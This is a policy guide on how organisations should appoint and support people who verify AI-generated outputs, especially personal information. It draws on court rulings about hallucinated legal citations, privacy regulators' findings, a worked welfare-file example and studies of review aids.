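Courts have gone further than privacy regulators in holding individuals responsible for checking. The main English ruling is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which covers two cases in which lawyers relied on court decisions that did not exist. The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using them in their work. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they would for a trainee's work.

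In the first case, a homeless man sued a London council, and his barrister's written argument cited five invented decisions. The barrister denied using AI. The court concluded that either the barrister had cited fake cases deliberately or the denial was untrue. In the second case, a claim for £89.4 million, a solicitor relied on research that the client had done partly with AI tools. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and one of the fakes bore the name of the judge reading the papers.

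| Person or body | Part in the case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Barrister, then still in training | Wrote and signed the argument with five fake cases | £2,000 in costs and referral to the regulator |
| Law centre | Ran the homeless man's case and did not check barristers' citations | £2,000 in costs |
| Supervising solicitor at the law centre | Approved a reply that brushed the council's warning aside | Referral to the regulator |
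| Paralegal at the law centre | Passed on the warnings and sent the reply as instructed | No fault |
| Solicitor and firm in the second case | Relied on the client's research | Referral to the regulator |
| Client in the second case | Supplied the false citations | No sanction in this judgment |
| Barrister in the second case | Advised against the application, apparently without noticing the fakes | No referral by the court |

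The results depended on what each person could and should have done. The paralegal's name was on the reply to the council, and an earlier judge could not have known who wrote it. Internal emails and notes of phone calls later showed that the barrister had drafted it and the solicitor had approved it. A claims handler who reports a fault should likewise keep a dated copy of the report.

The court also said that heads of chambers and managing partners must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that lawyers meet their duties, and that courts could ask in future hearings whether they had. Written guidance already existed, and the court found that publishing it was not enough.

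Several American courts have since made the duty to check a rule of procedure. Florida's courts will require lawyers, and people who represent themselves, to certify that what they cite exists and is accurate (LaGrone, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*). Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that Connecticut's judges extended the duty to evidence produced by generative AI and threatened sanctions that could end a case. In November 2026 the federal appeals court in Denver issued a rule requiring filers to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. From the start of 2027 the court can respond to a violation by striking the document, dismissing the appeal or making the offender pay some of the other side's legal fees. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations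 with new human fact-check rule*, calls the move unprecedented for a federal appeals court.

Henderson also reports researcher Damien Charlotin's finding that court cases involving hallucinated citations fell worldwide in 2026. Charlotin credits greater awareness and better models, so the decline is not clear evidence that certificates work.

England may rely on the lawyer's name instead of a certificate. The Civil Justice Council's *The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation that closed in April, proposed no further rules for most documents that name the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for them. Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* describes an exception, under which lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI to prepare witness statements for trial. The exception makes sense because a lawyer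 can't look up what a witness remembers the way they can look up a citation.

This model works well for a date of birth, which a handler can check against a form, but less well for a fraud score. Even lawyers need to check more than whether a case exists, since many of the genuine cases that the solicitor and client cited in the £89.4 million claim did not support their points.

### One name, a team or a job title

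The main reason to name one person is that people who share a task may each assume somebody else has done it. In the £89.4 million claim, a client, a solicitor and a barrister all handled the papers, and the fake citations still reached the judge. The law centre also relied on its barrister, and it had never occurred to the staff that a barrister would cite cases that did not exist.

Suppose one careful handler finds 70% of errors. Two handlers who work independently and just as carefully would find 91%. But if each relaxes because of the other and finds only 35%, together they would find about 58%, which is less than one careful handler would find alone.

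Naming an individual also has disadvantages. After a failure, managers can blame that person and stop looking for other causes. When the person is ill, either the work waits or a colleague approves it under the absent person's login, which makes the record false. Assigning verification to a job title such as "duty handler" still works when someone is on holiday or resigns, but on a busy day there may be no specific person filling that role.

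An insurer can avoid most of these problems by putting the job title in its policy and a name on each case. A rota shows who is verifying today and who is the deputy. If neither is at work, the output stays marked "not verified" and nobody relies on it. The insurer can keep the name in its internal record, because a claimant who has lost a payout needs a way to challenge the decision and doesn't need to know which employee checked a date.

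Some courts ask for more than one name. The law firm Ropes & Gray lists a December 2025 order by Judge Nina Wang, a federal judge in Colorado, that requires everyone who contributed to a filing to sign its AI certification. This prevents a senior lawyer from leaving a junior to take the blame, but it could also encourage each signer to rely on the others to check the work. An organisation that wants several signatures should have each person sign for a particular check, such as "I compared the dates with the application form".

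### What the verifier needs

Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to appoint "natural persons" as overseers who are competent, trained and authorised to do the job, and to support them (European Commission, *Article 26*). Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in which the wording is unchanged.

"Natural persons" means human beings, so a deployer cannot assign the task to a committee as a body or to another AI system, though the plural allows a team of people. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources but preserves their duties under other laws, so choosing a good verifier does not excuse a breach of data protection law. Article 26 does not require deployers to publish the verifier's name.

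*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. But a chart doesn't show whether the verifier can open the claimant's letters or has time to read them.

In practice, the legal wording comes down to six needs.

The person who verifies needs to know the subject. A handler who has read hundreds of repair invoices will notice one that charges for five tyres, but someone who knows only the software won't.

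The OAIC wants staff to understand a system's design and limits, and to anticipate when and why it may mislead them. For the summary tool, this means training handlers with real examples where it gave a claimant their spouse's date of birth, and telling them how often it misreads handwriting.

Under the checking formula used earlier, a 3% error rate justifies about six minutes of checking per summary, or six hours for 60 summaries. If the insurer allows only one hour, it has decided to leave 50 of the 60 without a proper check. It should record this as management's decision so that nobody later blames the verifier.

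The verifier needs access to the source material, because no one can tell whether a summary is true by reading only the summary. The OAIC expects staff to have the resources to verify input data too, since even an accurate summary is wrong if it is based on the wrong claimant's letters.

The verifier must be able to correct or reject an output without asking permission from someone whose targets depend on its approval. They also need a quick way to get the whole system paused. Article 26(5) requires deployers to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create certain serious risks. Someone must therefore have the power to suspend it, and the verifier may be the first to notice such a risk.

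The person who verifies outputs needs protection from penalties for rejecting them. If an insurer pays a bonus for claims closed per day, each rejected summary costs the handler money. The insurer can leave disputed files out of the target. It should also protect a handler who rejects an output for recorded reasons and turns out to be wrong, but not one who approves files without opening them. The OAIC wants staff to be able to explain why they accepted an output as well as why they rejected one. This helps because approval is the easier choice when a manager demands reasons only for rejections.

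### A sample appointment record

The entries below are for an invented handler who checks the insurer's claim summaries.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and outputs | Claim summary tool, version 4.2; names, dates of birth and policy numbers |
| Verifier | Maria Kovac, claims handler, Monday to Thursday |
| Deputy | Tom Reid, Fridays and during leave; if both are away, summaries stay marked "not verified" |
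| Subject knowledge | Six years in home and motor claims |
| Training | Swapped digits, spouses' dates and handwritten letters; completed 12 October 2026; repeat whenever the model changes |
| Time | Six minutes per summary, no more than 60 a day |
| Source material | Claimant's letters, application form and identity document |
| Powers | Correct or reject any summary; hold any decision that relies on it; ask the head of claims to pause the tool and get an answer the same day |
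| Protection | Rejections don't count against targets; no discipline for a reasoned rejection that proves wrong |
| Outside the verifier's responsibility | Errors that the source material cannot reveal; the tool's overall error rate; colleagues' use of unverified summaries |
| Manager answerable for the system | Head of claims |
| Legal duty to the claimant | Stays with the insurer |
| Next review | April 2027, or sooner if the daily number exceeds 60 |

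Both the verifier and the manager should sign the record. The verifier's signature confirms that the time, access and training exist, so Maria Kovac should refuse to sign if the head of claims has promised six minutes per summary but allowed two. Managers are most likely to leave out the line stating what the verifier is not responsible for, which is the line she will need most after something goes wrong.

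### Clinicians who must approve AI-written notes

Ambient scribing tools listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. NHS England's guidance on these tools requires the clinician to review and approve the draft, much as a lawyer must check a citation. The clinician's check is harder than the lawyer's. A lawyer can look up a case a month later, but often only the patient and the clinician know what the patient said, and the clinician may see another 20 patients that day.

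Suppose a draft records that the patient has no allergies, although nobody asked about them. A colleague reading it afterwards would have no reason to doubt such a routine sentence. The clinician who was in the room might notice, particularly if they read the draft before the patient leaves and can still ask.

The usual arrangement for deputies therefore doesn't work. A colleague can correct a drug's spelling but can't confirm that the patient mentioned chest pain unless there is a recording. If the clinician goes home ill, the note should stay marked as an unverified draft, and whoever treats the patient next should ask again about anything important.

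The clinician also needs time to check the notes. Checking 25 notes at two minutes each takes 50 minutes. If a practice buys the tool to save typing and then fills the saved time with extra appointments, the clinician loses the time meant for checking.

Approving one note doesn't make a clinician responsible for monitoring the software. A clinician who corrects the same mistake in ten notes should be able to report it to someone whose job is to get the tool fixed. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar division of responsibility for a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Radiologists or emergency doctors review the tool's flags for each patient, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and clinical safety officers watch for changes in the tool's performance.

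### When the person takes the blame for the system

Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failures. According to Chiodo and colleagues' summary of the argument, blaming that person can keep a faulty system in use. For example, an insurer can dismiss the handler who approved a bad refusal, treat the matter as closed, and leave the scoring tool unchanged.

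*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) criticises the oversight policies themselves. Green argues that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence does not support, and that they create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the harm. On this view, the welfare agency's reviewer does damage even before making a mistake, because the promise of a reviewer helped get a bad system approved.

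Wilson and colleagues call the public-relations version of this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They mention a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role and so gave companies a reason to claim human involvement. They also cite a review of over a hundred studies, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Their paper presents no new data, and they propose surveys and workplace observation to find out how often reviewers override a system.

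One reply is that blame need not fall on whoever is nearest to the error. The English judges cleared the paralegal, made the law centre pay as well as the barrister, and asked the regulator to consider whether the barrister's supervisors had met their obligations. But the judges had emails, witness statements and lawyers for both sides, and a handler facing an internal disciplinary meeting may have none of these. The employee in Uber's test car also faced criminal charges even though the company's safety culture was poor.

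Another reply is that the tool would still be flawed without a reviewer. If a welfare agency's tool wrongly flags a claimant, an officer who can read the file and keep the payment going is better than nobody. Green can accept this and still object to agencies using the officer to justify the tool. Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency show that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and then submit that case for public review.

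The critics are right that an organisation should first decide from test results whether a system is good enough to use, and that it should not count a reviewer as a safeguard until it has evidence that the reviewer catches errors. Their argument is much weaker against naming a verifier for a system that has passed those tests, because without a verifier the organisation may never notice the remaining errors.

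After a failure, the organisation should ask whether the verifier had the information to see the error, the time to look for it and the power to stop it. If any of these was missing, the manager who controlled it should be held responsible. This will be harder to establish where the verifier and the system worked through the decision together.

### How much choice people need before they feel responsible

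Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, measured how responsible overseers feel when a system narrows their options. They recruited 274 people online to watch ten short videos from a delivery drone. In each video, the drone got into difficulty and an alarm sounded. Ten seconds later, the screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

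A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Participants could choose from six, four, two or one action, depending on their group. The correct action was always available in the first nine videos. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one failure before rating their feeling of responsibility on a seven-point scale.

| | One action available | Two, four or six available |
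|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility for the outcome | Lower | Higher, with no significant difference among the three groups |
| Correct choices in the first nine videos | More | Fewer, with no significant difference among the three groups |
| Decision time | Faster | Slower, with no significant difference among the three groups |

The number of actions had a large effect on how responsible participants felt. A standard calculation from the published statistics suggests that it accounts for about 36% of the variation in their ranked ratings. Participants' ratings of their knowledge and of their causal part in the crash also varied with it. For the AI system's share of responsibility, the paper's abstract reports no change between groups, but its results section reports a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups. Any such effect was small, at about 4% of the variation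 by the same calculation.

Participants who were offered only one action could still reject it, but fewer than 2% of all decisions in the experiment were rejections. Faas and colleagues suggest that people saw rejection as a pseudo-choice because doing nothing would not have saved the drone. A handler whose screen offers only "approve" and "return to queue" is in a similar position if the returned file comes back unchanged the next morning.

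The experiment measured feelings of responsibility, not moral or legal responsibility. The participants were beginners, no real drone could crash, and nobody asked them about the company that had put them in charge. Employers should still worry that a second option made people feel as responsible as those with six, but did not make their decisions significantly more accurate. An insurer could therefore add a "reject" button and get handlers who sincerely accept the blame for errors they still can't detect. Asking handlers whether they feel responsible would not reveal this problem, so the insurer should check what they can see and what happens to a claim after they reject the output.

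## Verify personal information produced by AI

A verifier with enough time, access and authority still needs a method. Reading an AI output to see whether it sounds right catches few errors, so it is safer to check each claim in it against a source the AI did not write.

### Six steps

1. Split the output into single claims. "Her former husband, who is unemployed, stayed at the flat in August" contains three: they were married, he has no job, and he stayed there in August. Any one of them could be false while the others are true.
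2. Mark each claim as a fact, an inference or an opinion. A record or a witness could show a fact to be right or wrong. An inference is a conclusion drawn from facts, such as "he probably pays part of the rent". An opinion is a judgement, such as "she is a caring parent".
3. Rank the claims by the harm they would do if wrong, starting with those that could change the decision. The error rate and the harm together determine how long to spend. If time runs out, mark the remaining claims "not checked".
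4. Trace each claim to a source independent of the AI, and note the document and page.
5. Ask the person concerned when the records cannot settle a claim.
6. Confirm the claim, correct it, label it as a guess or delete it.

Marking claims is harder than it looks, because a single verb can contain a judgement. For example, "she refused to attend" adds a motive to the fact that she did not attend. An allegation contains two claims, that somebody said something and that it is true, and a note of a phone call proves only the first.

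A page number that an AI tool puts beside a claim shows the verifier where to look, but the verifier still has to read the page to confirm that it supports the claim. Two letters that repeat the same phone call are not independent and count as one source. A verifier who searches a thick file for support will usually find some, so they should also look for evidence against the most harmful claims.

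Under Australian privacy law, an organisation that generates personal information with AI must be able to show that collecting it directly from the person would be unreasonable or impracticable. The OAIC warns that this may be difficult if the organisation has an ongoing relationship with the customer. When asking the person, an open question such as "Who stayed with you in August?" works better than reading out the AI's version and asking for agreement. The answer is evidence from someone with a stake in the result, so the record should show who gave it. Sometimes asking is unsafe. For example, a child protection worker can't ask a suspected abuser to confirm what a child reported about him.

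### Look for what is missing

A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. The accuracy duty in Australian Privacy Principle 10 also covers completeness, but checking each claim cannot reveal a fact the summary omits.

Before reading the summary, the verifier can write down the questions the decision depends on, then look for the answers in the file. For a welfare payment, these questions might include who lives in the home, what the claimant has already told the agency and what would happen if the money stopped. Another method is to list the documents in the file, tick those the summary draws on, and open the rest. If the file is too long for that, the verifier should start with the newest documents and anything the claimant wrote.

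### A welfare file with ten claims

Rosa Lind, an invented claimant, receives a payment for single parents. A neighbour has phoned the agency about her, and an officer has to decide whether to stop the payment. An AI tool has summarised her file in ten claims. The officer's log looks like this:

| | Claim in the summary | Kind | Harm if wrong | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Born 9 April 1985 | Fact | Medium | Copy of passport | Confirmed |
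| 2 | Rents a flat at 12 Mill Street | Fact | Medium | Tenancy agreement | Confirmed |
| 3 | Rent is $310 a week | Fact | Medium | Rent notice, 1 July | Confirmed |
| 4 | Her son Leo lives with her | Fact | High | School enrolment record | Confirmed |
| 5 | Works 15 hours a week | Fact | High | Newest payslip on file was from May; Rosa sent November's when asked | Confirmed for November |
| 6 | Has $900 in savings | Fact | Medium | Bank statement, 31 October | Confirmed as at that date |
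| 7 | Her former husband, Martin Hale, stayed at the flat in August | Fact | High | Rosa's letter says it was her brother, Mark Lind; the school's record shows Mark collecting Leo that month | Corrected: "Her brother, Mark Lind, stayed at the flat in August" |
| 8 | Lives with a partner | Fact, as worded | High | Note of the neighbour's call, 2 September | Corrected: "A neighbour said a man had moved in. The agency has made no finding" |
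| 9 | Probably shares living costs with Martin Hale | Inference | High | None apart from claims 7 and 8 | Deleted |
| 10 | Would fall behind on rent within two months if the payment stopped | Inference about the future | High | Rent, wages and savings checked | Labelled: "AI prediction, not verified", with the system and data used |
| – | Missing: on 28 July Rosa told the agency that her brother would stay with Leo in August while she was in hospital | Fact | High | Agency's phone notes | Added |

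Each line should also include the officer's name and the date, and the officer should keep the original summary so a colleague can see what changed.

Claims 7, 8 and 9 support one another in describing a former husband who has moved back in and shares the bills, but the whole story is based on a confused name and one phone call. The same mistake can produce several sentences in an AI summary, so agreement between them does not corroborate them.

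None of the ten claims would have led the officer to July's phone notes. The officer found Rosa's call by opening the documents that the summary had not used. In that call, five weeks before the neighbour phoned, Rosa told the agency that a man was staying at the flat. Her call offers an innocent explanation that the officer has to weigh before stopping the payment, though it does not prove that the neighbour was wrong.

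### Claims that no record can confirm

No document can confirm claim 10, because it concerns future months. The officer can still check the inputs, whether the system suits the case, and what it leaves out.

The inputs are the easiest part to check. If Rosa earns $26 an hour, she makes $390 a week, which leaves $80 after rent. If everything else costs $250 a week, she is $170 short, and her savings last about five weeks. The prediction matches those figures, but it may still fit her case poorly if the developers built the system from the records of tenants with full-time jobs. It also doesn't account for whether her brother would lend her money.

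An insurance claims handler can check a fraud score of 0.8 in the same way. The software may have misread a $4,500 repair as $45,000 or never received the police report, or its developers may have tested it only on house claims when this claim is for a farm. Any of these is a good reason to disregard the score. If the handler finds no such problem, the score is still a guess, and the handler should log it as "inputs checked, prediction not verified".

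Waiting for the outcome rarely shows whether a single forecast was sound, because even well-calibrated 80% forecasts should be wrong one time in five. And if the agency keeps paying Rosa, nobody will learn whether she would have fallen behind without the money.

No record can show directly that a claimant "deliberately withheld" a fact, because that is a claim about motive. The verifier can list what the claimant knew, said and did, and leave the conclusion to the decision-maker. For an opinion, the verifier should ask who holds it and which facts support it. If no named person is willing to adopt an AI tool's opinion of someone's character, that opinion should come out of the file.

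### The doll in a Victorian court report

In 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help draft a report for the Children's Court about a young child's safety at home. The parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against that child. The report contradicted itself, according to *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) by OVIC, the state's privacy regulator. It recorded that the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the same doll among the parents' strengths, as evidence that they had provided "age-appropriate toys".

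The team manager reviewed and signed the report, and it went to the court. About a week later, a legal representative of the department noticed the unusual language and the poor risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision about the child.

A simple fact-check could have missed this error, because the doll existed and was a toy. The mistake was the opinion that it showed good parenting. A verifier who marked that as an opinion and asked which facts supported it would have looked up every mention of the doll, including the contradictory one in the same document. The worker told the department that they had checked ChatGPT's text to make sure it was relevant and made sense. OVIC doubted that the worker had taken that care, given what remained in the report.

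The legal representative caught the problem partly through the writing style, and the department later pointed to American spelling and overly elaborate sentences. Those clues are a poor safeguard, because a tool set to use Australian spelling and the department's own template might have produced none of them and still made the same error about the doll.

The investigation was harder because the department had records of staff visiting ChatGPT's website but not of what they had typed or received. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, had visited it in the second half of 2023. An internal review of one year's cases in the worker's wider unit found 100 with signs of possible ChatGPT use. If staff had kept each original output with a log of the checks, the department would have known which documents to re-examine.

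OVIC found that the department had breached its duties on accuracy and information security, because it relied on general policies and gave staff no specific rules or training on ChatGPT and similar tools. OVIC judged the risks in child protection too great to manage with policy and guidance alone, so it did not consider better verification a sufficient remedy. It ordered the department to block these tools for child protection staff until 5 November 2026.

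### The football match that never took place

In October 2025, West Midlands Police, in England, advised Birmingham's safety advisory group, which makes recommendations about large events, on a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. In its report of 24 October, the force wrote that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023. A list of past fixtures would have shown that this match never took place.

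*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), an interim letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, reports that the chief constable of West Midlands Police denied that the force had used AI, but another interviewee traced the error to a Microsoft Copilot search. The chief constable eventually acknowledged this in a letter to MPs, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

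The invented match was not personal information, but other parts of the report accused a group of people of violence in Amsterdam, where Maccabi had played Ajax in 2024. Cooke compared the report claim by claim with the Dutch evidence, which is what the force should have done before sending it:

| Claim in the police report | What the inspection found |
|---|---|
| Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200; the force's own records said about 2,000 |
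| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Maccabi fans committed serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions one assault on one driver |
| Several police officers were injured | One officer lost some hearing |

Cooke does not attribute these errors to AI. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query, but does not specify which.

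The claim about the river reversed attacker and victim, much as the summary of Rosa's file put one relative in another's place. The force could have caught the error by rereading the official Dutch reports, which it had reportedly already assessed. But some of the material bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. Some of the false statements had already appeared in a letter of 10 October, and the repetition may have made them look established. An officer had also thrown away the handwritten notes of a call with the Dutch police, so the inspectors could not establish what the Dutch had said.

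Both Cooke and the Home Affairs Committee concluded that the force had suffered from confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Looking for evidence against the most harmful claims is meant to counter this. Ranking claims by harm might have put the West Ham match near the bottom of the list, because a past fixture is weak evidence of risk, but the force should still have checked it, which would have taken a minute.

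The group advised banning away fans on 16 October, eight days before the report, so the invented match did not cause the original ban. The group's chair still intended to use the report to reconsider the ban. The police watchdog, the IOPC, says the 24 October briefing "underpinned" the decision, which is hard to reconcile with Cooke's dates. In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating the conduct of the former chief constable, three other officers and a staff member. It alleges, but has not found, that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings.

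### Source passages and AI explanations

Tracing claims takes time, and software can help by showing the relevant passage or explaining why an answer is right. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (March 2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues compared these aids. They asked 162 people to judge 15 AI answers about three news articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article. The other two could not open it and had either the three passages that best matched the answer's wording or an explanation written by a language model.

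| | Full article | Passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows can be calculated from the averages above them if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people with explanations were significantly worse at spotting wrong answers. This is hard to see in the overall figure because someone who accepted every answer would have scored 70%.

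The explanations also raised people's trust in the system that had produced the answers, which averaged 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the group with the full article. But people who saw the explanations trusted them no more than others trusted the article or passages, so asking verifiers whether they trust an explanation may not reveal its influence.

The participants were members of the public with little at stake. The researchers also prompted the model to justify whatever answer it was given, although its explanations sometimes said that a wrong answer was wrong. An explanation that gives reasons for and against an answer might do less harm. In an exploratory analysis, the disadvantage of explanations appeared for longer answers, such as lists and summaries, but not for short ones, such as a location. Case summaries are among the longer answers.

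A welfare agency could reasonably show passages beside each claim and keep the whole file one click away. When a passage doesn't settle a claim, the officer should open the file instead of rejecting the claim, since people who were shown passages rejected about one in six correct answers. Passages won't help much with omissions. A search based on the words of claim 7 would look for Martin Hale and August, and could easily miss a July phone call about Rosa's brother.

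### What a second model catches

An organisation could also ask another AI model to review the output. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 900 reviews of 30 documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean. The documents were pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. In some reviews, Opus 4.6 checked its own document, either in the original conversation or in a new one. In others, GPT-5.4 or one of two Gemini 2.5 models checked it.

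| Type of planted error | Found by the same model in a new session | Found by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 48% | 58% |
| Internal inconsistency | 37% | 53% |
| Context not handled | 13% | 26% |
| No way to recover from a failure | 19% | 34% |
| Missing function | 19% | 21% |

Even the best single reviewer found only about 40% of the errors. One review by the same model plus one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150, compared with 64 for two reviews by the same model. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference could be due to chance, so Song can't say whether the gain came from using a different model or a stronger one. The weakest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the same model.

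Reviewers also raised many false alarms. Fewer than 30% of GPT-5.4's findings matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real, unplanted defects. A common false alarm was the claim that a real feature or tool did not exist. A program matched findings to errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand.

The main experiment involved no records about people, and the reviewers had no source file to compare the documents with. A newer model with Rosa's whole file could do much better at noticing that Mark had become Martin. Missing functions in software are only loosely comparable to missing facts in a summary, but the low detection rate is a reason not to rely on a second model to find omissions. The second model's findings are useful as a list of places to look, but its approval should not count as a source in the log, because it can miss the same error.

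### What warnings do

The simplest aid is an on-screen disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The OAIC lists disclaimers among the steps organisations can take to support accuracy, but the evidence that disclaimers change behaviour is weak. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies relevant to people who get information from an organisation's AI tool, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it examined.

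In one of those studies, a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, warning medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they took the model's diagnostic advice. Bo and colleagues tested a permanent disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people solving logic problems and estimating quantities. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the test, but they generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. Spearing and colleagues found that discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements.

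Specific information looks more promising. When Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, those people detected more of its errors in three kinds of task. Kim and colleagues found that source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, which agrees with the experiment on passages and explanations.

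Most of this research concerns people using AI to finish a task of their own, not staff whose job is to verify. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that nearly all the studies measured whether people relied on an answer, and few measured whether they doubted or checked it. None compared different kinds of content, so nobody knows whether a warning about names would make an officer check names more carefully than dates. The welfare agency should still prefer a notice that its tool confuses relatives and reports allegations as findings, and can update it from the officers' logs.

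## Overturn a decision and correct what followed from it

The officer who checked Rosa Lind's file found, before anyone had made a decision, that an AI summary had misidentified her brother as her former husband. If the agency had already stopped her payment, it would have had to correct the summary and restart the payment as two separate steps.

### Rejecting, reversing and correcting

People use "overturn" for three different acts:

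| Act | When | Who can usually do it | What it has to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a recommendation | Before it takes effect | The officer handling the case | Nothing outside the agency, but the system may repeat the recommendation until someone records the rejection |
| Reverse a decision | After the agency has applied it | An official with the legal power to revise it, or a tribunal or court | Missed payments, debts, fees and later decisions that relied on it |
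| Correct the information | At any time | Whoever controls the source record | The wrong entry, copies held by others and conclusions drawn from it |

Doing only one of these can leave the harm in place. If the agency restarts Rosa's payment but leaves "lives with a partner" in her record, next month's automated check may stop it again. If it corrects the record but doesn't restart the payment, she still goes without the money.

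Sometimes the person who spots an error has no way to correct it. On 2 October 2024 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, launched a border watch-list system called Helios. Under the old system, a dedicated team had corrected mistakes in real time. Helios users could not amend records and had to report mistakes to the owner of the original data, but the Home Office had set up no dedicated way to report them. It had also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to correct anybody's record. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records.

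According to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), border officers got their first reporting system, a temporary one, on 25 October 2025, more than a year after the launch. By March 2026 officers had raised over 6,500 incidents through it, and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. The ICO does not describe Helios as an AI system, but any AI tool that draws on other bodies' data can have the same weakness. Before launch, an organisation should find out who can change each piece of information the tool reads, and how long a change takes.

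A fraud score is harder to correct than a name because, under the ICO's older AI guidance, the right to have inaccurate data corrected does not apply to a prediction that the organisation treats as a score. The claimant can still have wrong inputs corrected and can challenge how the insurer used the score. The insurer should then recalculate the score and mark the old one as superseded, not delete it, so that people can still see why a handler refused the claim.

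Article 19 of the GDPR, in both its EU and UK versions, requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell everyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. In Australia, the equivalent duty under Australian Privacy Principle 13 arises only if the person asks, so an agency there should tell people that they can ask. In either case, the organisation or agency can notify only the recipients it has kept a list of.

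### What the affected person can ask for

In the UK, a person who receives a significant, solely automated decision can use the four safeguards in Article 22C. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of the draft guidance of 31 March, explains how they should work.

**The explanation of the decision** has to cover this person's case, so repeating the privacy notice is not enough. An applicant refused a loan might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The ICO also wants the organisation to disclose whether another organisation's data influenced the result and, when it delivers the decision, to explain how to challenge it. If the agency told Rosa that its system had inferred that her former husband stayed at the flat in August, she could reply in one sentence, whereas a letter saying "your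 circumstances have changed" would give her nothing to answer.

**A chance to make representations.** The person can give their side and supply information the organisation missed.

**Human intervention.** Someone with the power to change the decision reviews it.

**A way to contest the decision.** The organisation needs a process for challenges or appeals and must tell people how to use it.

The ICO recognises that people may use the last three together. Rosa should therefore be able to get a review without filling in three forms or knowing the phrase "human intervention".

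The organisation must act without undue delay and within one month. It can take up to two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several, but it must explain the extension within the first month. Rosa's savings would last about five weeks, so an agency that took the full three months could still meet the deadline about eight weeks after her money ran out. Where the law allows, the agency should keep paying the benefit while it reviews the case.

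### A review after the decision is a different job

An officer is involved in the decision if they read Rosa's file before the payment stops, but is intervening in an existing decision if they read it because she complained.

Human intervention can help only the people who ask for it. If a system wrongly stops 100 payments and 20 claimants complain, reviewers can correct at most 20 of the errors. Spot checks might find some of the others, but the ICO does not count spot checks as human intervention, because the affected person has to be able to start the review.

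The reviewer should have the data the system used, the original facts and any new evidence from the person, and must consider all of it. Confirming that the software followed its rules would not be enough, since it may have applied them correctly to a false statement about Rosa's brother. The ICO wants the reviewer to meet much the same standards of authority and training as someone involved before the decision, and to record how they reviewed it.

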